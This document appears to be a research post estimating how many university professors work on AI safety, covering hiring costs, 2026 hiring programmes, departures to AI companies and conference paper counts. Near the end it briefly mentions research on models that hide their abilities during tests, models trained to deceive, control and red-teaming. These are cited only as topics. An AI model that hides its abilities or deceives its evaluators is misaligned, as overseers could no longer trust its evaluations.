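A senior computing professor costs about $260,000 a year with benefits, though this is a rough guess and star AI researchers cost more. At that rate, the annual income from a $10 million endowment would cover the professor and the stipends of five to eight research assistants. The income from Arizona's $2 million wouldn't cover even a junior professor's salary in most computing departments, so the university must be paying for much of the post some other way. Arizona's donor gave a further $1.5 million to recruit engineering faculty.

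State funding gives a lower figure for a basic post. University at Albany's *UAlbany Launches Massive Artificial Intelligence Cluster Hire of 27 Faculty* credits the hiring to $5.2 million from New York's budget, or about $193,000 per post. If the state provides that every year, an endowment of roughly $4 million to $5 million per post would produce the same income. The 27 posts were spread over many subjects, some much cheaper than computer science. Albany didn't fill them all at once. Its undated page *AI Faculty Cluster Hire* reports 18 people hired.

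### The hiring programmes of 2025 and 2026

Most new AI posts come from large programmes paid for largely out of university budgets. The University of Wisconsin–Madison opened a College of Computing and Artificial Intelligence in July 2026. The college has $100 million in gifts and more than $50 million a year from the university, and it plans 50 new faculty posts. Together with an earlier programme, that brings Madison's new AI-related hires to more than 100. The announcement lists trust, fairness and privacy among the college's subjects but does not mention AI safety. Sharon Li, one of the core nineteen, already works at Madison, so a safety candidate would have at least one ally there.

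WashU is the only one of the four large programmes below that has reserved part of its hiring for governance. It plans to hire more than 30 people over three years in four areas, one of which is "Agentic AI: governance, society and institutions". An agentic system carries out tasks with little supervision, such as booking travel or writing and running code. If WashU divides the posts evenly, seven or eight would go to this area. Some of those hires might study AI agents in the workplace or the agents' effect on politics, which may not count as safety.

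| University | New posts | What it is looking for | Posts named for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, science division | 5.5 searches | Scientists who apply AI | 0 |
| Wisconsin–Madison, new college | 50 | AI, computing and related fields | 0 |
| WashU | more than 30 | Four areas, including governance of AI agents | 0 |
| Chicago | 20 | Scholars who use AI in their own fields | 0 |
| Binghamton, School of Computing | 4 | Safe and secure AI, alignment and interpretability | 4 |

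That makes about 110 posts, of which only Binghamton's four have safe or secure AI, alignment or safety in the title. If safety researchers get those four, half of the posts in WashU's governance area (four) and one in twenty of the rest (about five), the total would be about 13 hires over several years, including some people whom other universities already employ. One in twenty is a guess and may be generous, because it is several times the share of computing faculty who appear on the two lists of safety professors.

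### Eighty researchers and four openings at Binghamton

Binghamton's openings come alongside the largest American gift so far for a university centre on AI safety whose costs include faculty. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) reports that the governor of New York announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research in January, with $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Bloomberg co-founder and Binghamton graduate. SUNY added $25 million for research facilities.

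According to Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, the $30 million gift is operating money for the centre's leaders, faculty researchers and research. The $25 million is for a building and equipment, so only the gift can pay salaries. The university calls the $25 million "proposed" and says it is still asking the state for money for a permanent building. The capital funding also came with the condition that Binghamton change its branding to match SUNY's name and logo.

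The state relaunched the centre on 10 November 2026, adding "New York" to its name and announcing a much larger number of researchers. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* described 80 researchers at Binghamton who would test AI systems for safety and security, but these are almost certainly not 80 new jobs. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reported that more than 80 New York scientists would contribute, and ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) reported that the centre would bring together 80 experts from around the state. The interim directors, Cornell Tech dean Greg Morrisett and Columbia vice-president for research Jeannette Wing, already have senior university jobs.

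The cost supports the same conclusion, since eighty people at Albany's $193,000 each would take about $15 million a year and use up the gift in two years.

Binghamton University's *Open Faculty Positions in the School of Computing* is a better sign of new posts. It listed four openings in early December 2026. One is for an associate or full professor of "Safe AI and Society". The other three are "Senior Faculty-Level or Equivalent" positions in AI safety foundations, in secure AI and agents, and in interpretability, alignment and safe scientific AI. "Or equivalent" allows a research appointment without tenure, and may also be a way to hire people from industry who lack a teaching record.

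Binghamton University has also advertised a tenured full professorship in trustworthy AI, with AI safety listed first among the areas, and SUNY's Empire Innovation Program pays part of the cost. With this and the AI and Society post, there are at most six new posts. Four is the safer number because the later openings may have replaced the earlier ones, and the strict count should include none of them until Binghamton announces who has been appointed.

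Binghamton may also gain safety professors without hiring them. SUNY promised a national search for leaders and "affiliated faculty", a phrase that can mean existing professors with an extra title. Among the university's examples of its current AI research, Zhaohan Xi's work on making large models more secure is close to robustness, but Shiqi Zhang's work on robots for visually impaired people is not.

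It is also unclear who will pay for the posts once the gift runs out. If SUNY spends the $30 million over ten years, it will have $3 million a year. Four senior posts would take more than half of that, at $400,000 to $500,000 each, which is about what a $10 million endowment would provide in a year. If the holders have tenure, SUNY will have to find money elsewhere to keep paying them after the gift is spent. If the donors had asked SUNY to invest the $30 million instead, it would support about three such posts indefinitely and leave nothing for research.

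### Donors who pay for posts, and what they ask for

No philanthropy that specialises in AI safety appears to have endowed a professorship in the subject. The nearest cases are the Binghamton gift, which has not been announced as an endowment, and chairs in neighbouring subjects.

Donors who endow chairs usually choose the subject and let the university choose the person. At Virginia, the provost and president select the holder, the governing board approves the choice, and the holder reports directly to the university's leaders. Harvey Mudd College's *Harvey Mudd Establishes New Endowed Professorship* (2026) announced a chair in human-centred AI whose holder must combine teaching, scholarship and building things with students. The college teaches only undergraduates, so the holder won't train PhD students.

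The University of Toronto's Hinton chair is only loosely tied to safety. BetaKit's *University of Toronto establishes AI research chair* reported that Google gave C$10 million, which the university matched, for a chair named after Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known people warning about advanced AI. But the chair is in artificial intelligence generally, and its title would not stop Toronto from hiring someone with no interest in Hinton's warnings. His safety work is based at the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which, as University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* describes, a 2019 gift created. Gillian Hadfield, the institute's first director, is now at Johns Hopkins. An endowment stays with the university when a professor leaves, but it doesn't guarantee that the next holder will work on safety.

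Tenure also limits donors because a tenured professor can change subject, so a donor who pays for an alignment chair may end up with a specialist in medical imaging. Funders of projects have more control because they can decline to renew. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists Schmidt Sciences awards of $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability research, and a $500,000 grant for AI safety that three Ohio State professors have already won. Such grants pay mostly for students and other temporary costs.

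Time may matter even more to these funders than control. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call would have paid for four $10 million chairs or eighty $500,000 projects. Its *Request for Proposals* noted that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. An endowment pays out 40 to 50 percent of its original value over ten years, so a funder who believes that forecast would leave at least half the money unspent when it was needed most. A funder who doubts the forecast, or who expects the safety problem to last beyond the decade, has a much better reason to endow a chair.

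A cheaper arrangement is for a donor to pay for the first years of a tenure-track post, after which the university takes over the salary. Binghamton University is hiring four "Simons Empire" faculty fellows on the tenure track, two in mathematics and statistics and two in physics. The name suggests that the Simons Foundation, a donor to the state's shared AI computing centre, is paying at least part of the cost. The mathematics post is for the theory of AI, not safety, but a safety funder could copy the idea. At Albany's $193,000 a year, five years of a post would cost just under $1 million, so $40 million would start about 40 posts, or 20 if AI specialists cost twice as much. Universities would have to agree to keep the people afterwards, and many would refuse during a hiring freeze.

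The cheapest way to add a safety professor is to persuade an existing professor to change subject. According to Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins University — Course Buyouts*, Open Philanthropy recommended $94,600 to Johns Hopkins in April 2025 for course buyouts, which release a professor from teaching. The grant was meant to give Anqi Liu time to explore and prepare for AI safety work, and it included a retreat on the subject for her and her PhD students. It cost about a hundredth as much as a $10 million chair, and Hopkins was already paying Liu's salary. She could still decide to keep her old subject after exploring AI safety.

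## How many of these professors leave for AI companies?

Of the roughly 50 professors on the strict count, at least three have taken full-time jobs at AI companies: Samuel Bowman at Anthropic, Anca Dragan at Google DeepMind and Dawn Song at Meta. These three are among the 22 best-documented professors. If the others had left at the same rate, the total would be about seven, but companies mostly recruit well-known people, so the others have probably left less often. The true number is probably between three and seven.

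### The departures of 2026

In July 2026 The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. De Agostini (2026), summarising the article in *Intelligenza artificiale*, notes that observers think the real number is higher. Anthropic's recent recruits included an economist from Stanford, a theoretical physicist from Maryland, a philosopher from Texas and the head of Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer science, which houses CHAI. OpenAI had hired mathematicians and specialists in black holes and string theory. Few of these people worked mainly on AI safety.

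Even so, safety professors seem much more likely than other academics to go to these companies. If all 80 had come from computing departments in the United States and Canada, they would be about 1 percent of the 7,478 faculty there. The rate for safety professors is 3 of 50, or 6 percent. The comparison is rough, partly because the 7,478 include teaching staff whom AI companies rarely recruit. But The Atlantic would need to have missed more than 350 people for the two rates to match.

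The Information reported in the same month that departures had sped up. According to 张, its examples include Song's co-founders, Sanmi Koyejo and Bo Li, who also went to Meta; Maissam Barkeshli, a physicist who joined Anthropic; and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, who had gone on leave to Google DeepMind in March. Koyejo and Li have both published on testing language models for poor robustness and other weaknesses. They belong in the broad count, and on a generous reading Li also belongs in the strict one. Neither is on the Future of Life Institute's list.

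A list of names can't show how much faster professors are leaving. The best earlier count is by the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who found 211 departures of AI faculty from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year across all of AI. According to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, 149 of them took industry jobs and 62 left to found start-ups. The Atlantic's 80 isn't directly comparable because it is the number of professors at four companies at one moment.

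A professor can leave a university to work on safety. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, won the most prestigious prize in mathematics in July 2026, and Tiku reports that minutes later he announced he was joining OpenAI's safety division. He is on leave from Toronto. He was never a safety professor, so his move doesn't lower either count, and if he returns and keeps working on safety, Toronto will have gained a safety professor.

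### Who leaves, and who comes back

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched publications to US Census Bureau employment records to follow the employers and quarterly pay of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. It counted people as AI researchers if the field they published in most was AI or one of six closely related fields, such as computer vision or data science. Earlier studies mostly relied on surveys or publications, and people who leave universities tend to publish less, so those studies lost track of them.

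| | Start of the period | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay of the top 1 percent in industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Yearly pay of the top 1 percent in universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Share leaving universities each year, under 40 | 3.1% | 6.6% |
| Share leaving universities each year, 40 and over | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The pay gap at the top grew from about $294,000 to about $1.5 million a year, in 2015 dollars. The actual gap is probably larger because the records leave out unexercised stock options.

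The 6.6 percent exit rate is too high for assistant professors because the dataset counts PhD students as researchers once they have published one paper. A student who graduated and took a job at Google could therefore appear as someone leaving academia. But the data end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT, and competition for AI researchers has become much fiercer since then, which would make the figure too low. It isn't clear which error is larger.

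If half of the 50 safety professors are under 40, about two would leave each year at the 2021 rates. The core nineteen account for 87 professor-years from 2022 to 2026, based on how many were in the strict count at the end of each year. Two of them, Bowman and Dragan, left for companies in that time. That is a lower rate, 2.3 percent a year, or about one departure a year among 50 professors.

About 70 percent of the people who moved to industry were still there up to five years later, so at most 30 percent had gone back to a university. This supports Joey Gonzalez's guess that most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies will stay there. But the dataset counts professors on leave at a company as having moved, because it classifies people by their best-paid job. It also includes new PhDs, who had no university job to go back to. The share of professors who return could therefore be higher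 than 30 percent.

### Leave, part-time jobs and Harvard's compromise

Professors can take a leave of absence to work for a company without resigning, as at Berkeley and NYU. The company usually pays their salary during the leave, so the university saves money and can hire a temporary teacher, but it cannot permanently fill the position.

爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese commentary, repeats The Atlantic's report that some courses had stopped because the professor had gone on leave to an AI company. It adds that when a well-known professor leaves, PhD students also lose the person who writes their references, introduces them to other researchers and runs their research group.

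A leave can also turn into a resignation. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois who has written about detecting lies in language models, went on leave to Anthropic. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced in March that he would leave Illinois for good in the autumn. This is a clearer loss than Bowman's leave, but it may be easier for the university to manage because Illinois can now ask for permission to hire someone else, while NYU has been waiting for more than four years.

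A company job does less harm to a university when the professor stays on part-time. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that before ChatGPT, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would often let established academics keep at least a part-time university post, so they could go on teaching and training graduate students. Some professors told Fortune that nothing had changed, while one NYU academic said the arrangement had become rarer because competition for talent was so intense.

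The Census data end too early to settle the question. The share of AI researchers at universities who held more than one job rose from 9.9 percent between 2001 and 2016 to 11.5 percent between 2017 and 2021, while the rate barely changed among scientists in general. These figures leave out most consulting, which American employers report on a different tax form, so the real rates are higher.

Harvard formalized the part-time arrangement in 2024, when the provost's office introduced the Catalyst Professorship. Harvard's *Catalyst Professorship fosters collaboration with the private sector* describes it as a part-time senior post whose holders can work for a company while they keep their teaching commitments. The three holders so far are Doug Melton, a stem cell scientist who works at Vertex Pharmaceuticals; Michael Brenner, an applied mathematician who works at Google; and Boaz Barak, a theoretical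 computer scientist who was appointed in autumn 2025 and works on safety and alignment at OpenAI.

Barak says he values using what he learns in industry to teach AI safety at Harvard. Harvard doesn't say how he divides his time, and he probably has less of it for PhD students than before. Still, Harvard students can take a safety course from someone who works on the problem inside a leading company, which they couldn't do if he had gone on full leave.

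The scheme won't help with most departures, because it is only open to people "of the highest academic distinction". The people most likely to leave are under 40, and many of them are assistant professors who would not qualify. An assistant professor who works half-time at a company also has half as much time to build a tenure record.

| Arrangement | Courses | PhD students | The post |
|---|---|---|---|
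| Full leave | A temporary teacher takes over, or the course stops | Remote supervision or a new supervisor, and usually no new students | Blocked until the professor decides |
| Resignation | A gap until the university hires someone | A new supervisor | Open, if the dean agrees to refill it |
| Part-time company job | Some or all continue | The same supervisor, with less time | Still filled |
| Catalyst Professorship | Continue | The same supervisor, probably with less time | Still filled, part time |

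These are the usual effects, but some professors on leave still meet their students every week, and some who aren't on leave hardly meet theirs at all.

### The core nineteen in late 2026

The table sorts the core nineteen by their main work outside the university. It leaves out advisory roles and stakes in start-ups, which are common in computer science. The two part-time company jobs are widely known but were not checked against current contracts, so either could have ended or become full time.

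| Situation | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| On leave at an AI company | Bowman (Anthropic), Dragan (Google DeepMind) | 2 |
| On leave at a non-profit | Krueger (Evitable) | 1 |
| At the university, with a part-time job at an AI company | Grosse (Anthropic), Veitch (Google DeepMind) | 2 |
| At the university, and leading a non-profit | Russell (International Association for Safe and Ethical AI), Steinhardt (Transluce), Tegmark (Future of Life Institute) | 3 |
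| No such outside post known | Abate, Conitzer, Fisac, Hadfield-Menell, He, Jin, Li, Osborne, Torr, Tramèr, Yampolskiy | 11 |

Sixteen of the nineteen are not on leave, but only 11 have no large commitment elsewhere. Thirteen is a fair count of those working fully at their universities. It includes those 11 plus Russell, whose association is small, and Tegmark, who has long combined his two jobs. It excludes Steinhardt because running an organisation the size of Transluce is close to a full-time job.

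By this measure, two of the nineteen professors have left entirely for companies, and two more work partly for them. One has left entirely for a non-profit, and three more work partly for non-profits. Non-profits have therefore drawn as many of these professors as companies have, despite paying much less, although people usually discuss departures as a problem of company pay.

The two lists can also include professors who have left. The Future of Life Institute still lists Samuel Albanie as an assistant professor at Cambridge, though he moved to Google DeepMind. If he has given up the Cambridge post, he should be removed from the count. There may be a few similar cases among the people who are on only one list.

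### The yearly balance

The number of safety professors rises when universities hire new ones or existing professors take up safety, and falls when professors leave or drop the subject. The count here includes only professors working at their universities, so a professor on full leave counts as having left until they return.

Seven of the core nineteen professors were already safety researchers when universities hired them, all in the past ten years. At that rate, a group of 50 would gain about two people a year. Six of the seven were hired between 2019 and 2022, and at the rate for those years the group would gain about four a year. The big hiring programmes of 2025 and 2026 might raise that to five.

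Eight of the nineteen changed subject over the same ten years, which is also about two a year for a group of 50. But nearly all of them switched around the release of ChatGPT. There may be another wave like that, or most of the professors willing to switch may already have done so. A range of one to four a year covers both possibilities.

The low estimate of one departure a year comes from the record of the core nineteen. The high estimate of four a year is a rate of 8 percent, above the 2021 rate for researchers under 40. None of the nineteen seems to have stopped working on safety, but that is weak evidence, because someone who lost interest years ago probably wouldn't be on both lists. The range of zero to two for professors who stop working on safety is a guess.

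| Professors per year | Low growth | High growth |
|---|---|---|
| New hires who mainly study safety | +2 | +5 |
| Professors who take up safety | +1 | +4 |
| Departures, minus returns | −4 | −1 |
| Professors who drop safety | −2 | 0 |
| Change in the total | −3 | +8 |

The middle of each range gives a gain of two or three professors a year, or about 5 percent, compared with 12 to 20 percent a year since 2016. The low and high cases are unlikely in a typical year because each requires every value to be at its least or most favorable. None of the values accounts for a funding slump, which could raise or lower departures.

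As a rough check on the gains, 30 people joined the Future of Life Institute's list after April 2024, or about 12 a year. If between a tenth and a half of them mainly study safety, the share used in the strict count for people on one list, the list gained between one and six safety professors a year. Some of them were probably safety professors before they joined, and the list misses others. This suggests that total gains are nearer the lower end of the three to nine in the table.

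If everything else stays at its middle value, growth would stop if about five professors left each year. That is more than four times the departure rate among the core nineteen, but departures in 2026 may come close to five. In a few weeks that summer, Meta hired one professor from the strict count and two others who might belong in it.

Counting posts instead of working professors makes losses look smaller, because the post of a professor on leave is still counted until they resign. A university might therefore report a stable number of safety posts for years while fewer and fewer of the professors who hold them teach or supervise anyone.

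### What the field loses and what it keeps

The easiest loss to estimate is PhD supervision. A professor with six PhD students, each taking about five years, produces a little more than one new PhD a year. If three to seven safety professors are away, the field trains roughly four to eight fewer researchers a year, unless other professors take on extra students. Some will, but good supervisors often have no room for more. Companies don't make up the difference, because they mostly hire people who have finished their training. 爱范儿 cites an estimate that new graduates made up 7 percent of hires at big technology companies in 2024.

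Researchers who move to industry also publish less. Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who moved from a university to industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry published about 65 percent fewer papers a year than the comparison suggests they would have. They had averaged about two papers a year, so a drop of that size would leave less than one. Over the same period, their patents rose by about 530 percent, from only about one per person every 17 years.

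The 65 percent figure may not apply to safety professors. The comparison leaves out anyone who spent less than four years in industry. It also covers moves between 2004 and 2018, when company labs published fairly freely. De Agostini describes company research as much more closed now, which would make the loss larger today. But De Agostini also notes that the papers companies still publish tend to be about safety rather than what their best models can do, so safety researchers who join a company may keep publishing more than most others who make the move.

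The people who leave also get resources that a university can't offer. According to 爱范儿, Dragan said when she joined Google DeepMind that she needed the data, computing power and budget to research the safety of the most advanced models. University labs built about 65 percent of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and less than 10 percent in the 2020s, according to the same commentary. Some safety questions, such as whether a new model hides its abilities during tests, can only be studied on the largest models. For those questions, a professor may well do more good at a company than at Berkeley with six students and a small computing budget.

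This argument is much weaker for work that requires independence. Someone employed by Google can't credibly judge Google's models as an outsider, however honest they are. Akcigit and colleagues similarly say that universities are well placed to check companies' claims and to do long-term research on robustness and alignment that companies may neglect. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley, told The Information that departures also weaken open models, which outsiders can download and study. Before he left for Meta, Koyejo supervised a Stanford PhD student who developed one of these models, Marin 32B.

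Gonzalez told The Information that professors would ideally go to a company, learn how the most advanced systems are built, then come back and teach their students, but he doubts this will happen often. If it did, a few years of leave would be worthwhile for the university.

How much a university loses also depends on how many safety professors it has. According to Schneier on Security, strong institutions, such as the Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Massachusetts, keep working long after any one person leaves. NYU's Alignment Research Group, which has continued since Bowman's departure, fits that argument on a small scale. Few universities have more than one professor who mainly studies safety, and where there is only one, a single resignation can end the programme.

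## How much of the field's research comes from professors?

Professors probably lead between 60 and 85 percent of the AI safety papers at the three leading machine learning conferences. That share affects how much the field loses when a professor leaves. Most of the professor-led papers are by people who mainly study something else. The conferences leave out much of the work that companies and non-profits do, and people in the field disagree sharply about what the average academic paper is worth.

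### Counting every paper since 2019

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The most prestigious are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which accept between 20 and 30 percent of submissions. In July 2026, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* sorted all 55,794 papers that the three had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

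| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety's share of accepted papers grew 25-fold in seven years. If NeurIPS 2026 accepts about 5,000 papers and safety has the same share there, the 2026 total will be a little over 1,400 safety papers. The study's count of accepted papers closely matches the conferences' own figures. ICLR (2026) reported 5,357 and ICML (2026) reported 6,552, together 70 fewer than the study counted.

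The model reads only abstracts and will make mistakes, but the 2019 results limit how many papers it can have wrongly labelled as safety. It labelled nine of that year's 2,701 papers as safety, so even if all nine were wrong, it mislabelled only 0.3 percent of papers in this way. At the same rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it labelled as safety in 2026 would be errors. A bigger worry is that the wording of abstracts has changed. Someone who wrote about "robust image classification" in 2019 may now mention the safety of language models, and the classifier can't distinguish new research from new wording. New wording must explain some of the rise, but probably not most of it, since topics such as red-teaming language models (attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses) hardly existed in 2019.

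### Safety organisations and funders

The study also searched the text of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked every match to distinguish authors who worked at an organisation from those who only thanked it. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed link.

The linked share fell from 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 to 150 of the 954 with retrievable text in 2026, or 16 percent. The listed organisations publish more every year, but everyone else's output has grown faster. The compilers think they missed about 10 percent of affiliations, and adding those would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 percent.

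MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, led the most papers (48), followed by Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Mila's count is somewhat high because it includes some papers that its members only co-wrote or mentored. Companies counted as leading a paper only if their employees led it. DeepMind has 107 papers with at least one co-author from the company, OpenAI has 74 and Anthropic has 51.

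Open Philanthropy is the safety funder credited most often, appearing in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, or about 5 percent of safety papers. The Long-Term Future Fund appears in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Most of the other papers probably relied on government grants, university budgets or companies, which a list of safety funders would largely miss. Acknowledgments are also an imperfect record of funding, and the search covered only the first part of them.

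### How many of the other papers did professors lead?

In 2026, 804 safety papers had no link to any organisation or funder on the list. Professors did not write all of them. Companies not usually considered safety organisations, such as IBM and Tencent, also publish on safety, and some authors work for government institutes or for themselves. Other authors have two employers. According to AI World, many of the leading researchers at NeurIPS 2025 combined a university role with a research position at a large AI company.

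Professors also led some of the 150 linked papers, because Mila is on the list and Open Philanthropy pays for research at universities.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough comparison between universities and companies. It covers generative AI papers from six American universities and five AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities had 795 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies had 383. When each institution was credited only for its share of a paper's authors, the figures were 438 and 255, giving the universities 63 percent. The five companies include most of the industry's best-known labs, but the six universities are a tiny part of academia, so the worldwide share for universities should be well above 63 percent.

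The table below uses this to estimate how many of the 954 papers in 2026 had a professor as senior author, the person who runs the group and is usually listed last. Students will have done most of the daily work on nearly all of them.

| Papers in 2026 | Number | Share led by professors (a guess) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to a safety organisation or funder | 150 | 25 to 50 percent | 38 | 75 |
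| Not linked | 804 | 70 to 90 percent | 563 | 724 |
| Total | 954 | 63 to 84 percent | about 600 | about 800 |

This is three or four times the 21 percent of technical staff who work at universities in McAleese's dataset. Both figures could be about right, since his dataset leaves out many academics and many reports from companies and non-profits don't appear at the conferences.

The roughly 50 professors on the strict count can't have led 600 to 800 papers. Even if each led four safety papers across the two conferences, which would be a very good year, that would make only 200. Professors whose main subject is something else would then have led the other 400 to 600. At two papers each, there would be 200 to 300 of them, and 250 to 350 professors in total. A few of these senior authors will not hold permanent posts, but the broad count also includes people who published elsewhere or not at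 all that year, so its upper figure of 300 is probably too low.

The study's open data would allow a much better estimate. Every safety paper in it links to OpenReview, the website where the conferences run their peer review, and authors' profiles there usually give job titles and dates. Looking up the last authors of 200 randomly chosen papers would take a few days and give the professors' share to within about seven percentage points.

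Lodha (2025), in *ML Publication Trends*, used a language model to sort authors' affiliations at the same three conferences into academia and industry, up to 2024. Matching titles against this data may be a quicker way to count how many of the 585 safety papers from 2019 to 2024 had university authors. The data omits ICLR 2020, and the count would not separate professors from students.

Sorting authors' affiliations is difficult. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, sorted them for 20,549 papers at two other AI conferences and found that about 9 percent had both academic and company authors. Their automatic methods disagreed about 1,842 institution names, which people took about 35 hours to sort by hand. The study also treated every institution that wasn't a company as academic. In AI safety, that rule would count the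 work of non-profits as academic.

### A broader definition of safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which covers research far beyond three conferences, estimated in its previous edition that about 45,000 AI safety articles came out between 2018 and 2023, or 2 percent of all AI research. An older edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, estimated about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, also 2 percent.

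The latest data, from 2019 to 2024, imply that safety makes up a slightly higher share of AI research, about 3 percent. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. For AI as a whole, Chinese authors' 459,932 articles are 25 percent of the total, which implies about 1.8 million. As a check, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes nearly 200,000 articles on medical AI as roughly 10 percent of AI research, which implies a total of almost 2 million.

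ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. That includes testing systems, explaining their decisions and removing bias. ETO would count a paper on whether software that finds tumours still works on another hospital's scans. The conference study would probably put that paper under reliability, because its safety class is for the most advanced AI and for systems that pursue the wrong goals. ETO mostly leaves out public policy, so it would not count much of what the law and politics professors write.

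| Count | Years | Safety papers | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference study | 2019–2024 | 585 | 31,566 | 1.9% |
| ETO | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 1.8 million | about 3% |
| Strauss and colleagues, six universities | January 2020–March 2025 | 438 | 3,578 | 12% |

ETO counts nearly a hundred times as many safety papers as the conference study for the same years. Safety's share of AI papers is only a little higher in ETO's count, because the total includes a very large literature on uses of AI, where safety is rarely the main subject. Strauss and colleagues found a share of 12 percent because they counted only papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, and included reliability and bias as safety topics.

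The definition also changes how important companies look. In ETO's data, the ten companies with the most safety articles have 1,787 between them, about 3 percent of the total. Their true share is lower, because ETO counts an article once for every organisation with an author on it, according to its *Documentation*. In Strauss and colleagues' comparison, the five companies had 37 percent of the papers.

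Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. Citations partly reflect fame, since a paper about a model that millions of people use will attract more of them. Even so, counting papers probably makes professors look more important to the field than they are, especially since it leaves out the research that companies keep private.

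### Leech's argument about neighbouring subjects

None of these counts shows how much a paper on a neighbouring subject helps with alignment. Gavin Leech, who was a PhD student when he wrote *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, based his case that such academics rival the dedicated field on a formula for the relevant share of academic AI research:

R = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that makes present systems safer. CS is the part of C that also helps present safety. SL is the part of S that will also help control much more advanced systems.

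As an invented example, suppose 90 percent of AI research is on capabilities and 10 percent on present safety, and both overlaps are 10 percent. R would then be (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.1), or 1.9 percent. With 90,000 academic AI researchers, which is within Leech's range, the equivalent of about 1,700 people would be doing relevant work. His 80 percent discount for work not aimed directly at the problem leaves the equivalent of about 340 dedicated researchers. The dedicated field was smaller than that at the time, and one review of its work in 2019 named about 110 AI researchers.

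The formula multiplies both halves by SL, so if making today's systems safe has nothing in common with controlling far more capable ones, SL is zero and so is the whole contribution. Leech believed that at least some of the work would carry over. He named nine academic contributions from the previous two decades or so, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from their behavior, and adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them.

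The commenter who argued that alignment needs focused attention also noted that Leech considered two contributions from the dedicated field, both from about a single year, more significant than the nine. If the dedicated field did 70 percent of the useful work, as the same commenter guessed, then the invented values and a count of 110 dedicated researchers imply a discount of about 97 percent.

Another commenter, Vojta, asked how much less useful research becomes when the researcher doesn't know that AI could be an existential risk. He thought the loss might be 10 percent, but wouldn't have been surprised by 98 percent. In the example, a 10 percent discount leaves the equivalent of about 1,540 researchers and a 98 percent discount leaves 34. The argument can't settle much by itself when one unknown can change the result 45-fold. Leech seems to have accepted this, later writing that "the numbers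 are wrong and the argument is sound".

### The 2026 papers as a test

Leech also predicted that ordinary academic incentives might one day produce more safety research than the dedicated field. By number of papers, this has happened, since 84 percent of the 2026 safety papers have no link to the safety organisations and funders on the list. The number of safety papers also grew surprisingly fast, from 101 to 370 in a single year. Critics of *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a later essay that urged the field to become a respected academic subject, had complained that universities were too slow. One thought academia might solve alignment in 100 years when the world needed a solution in 10.

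The data don't allow a direct test of Leech's formula, because the study puts reliability and fairness in other classes, which contain much of the neighbouring work. The 999 papers are already about advanced AI, and they fit his forecast better than his estimate for 2020.

The topics give some support to his critics. Of the 2,328 papers since 2019, 657 are on interpretability, 457 on alignment training, 298 on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming. These four topics make up 73 percent of the total, and each is useful to companies or interesting to machine learning researchers who never think about extinction. Very few papers are on topics that make sense mainly to someone worried about AI systems working against people. Nine are on control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Five are on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to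 deceive or misbehave so that researchers can study the problem. Two are on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests of their own.

This is about what one would expect if academics mostly came to safety from neighbouring subjects. The gaps may matter more than one would think from the totals. As another commenter on Leech's essay pointed out, neglecting one part of safety is harmless if another part can take its place, but not if the field needs both. If control is indispensable, for example, interpretability papers can't make up for a lack of work on it.

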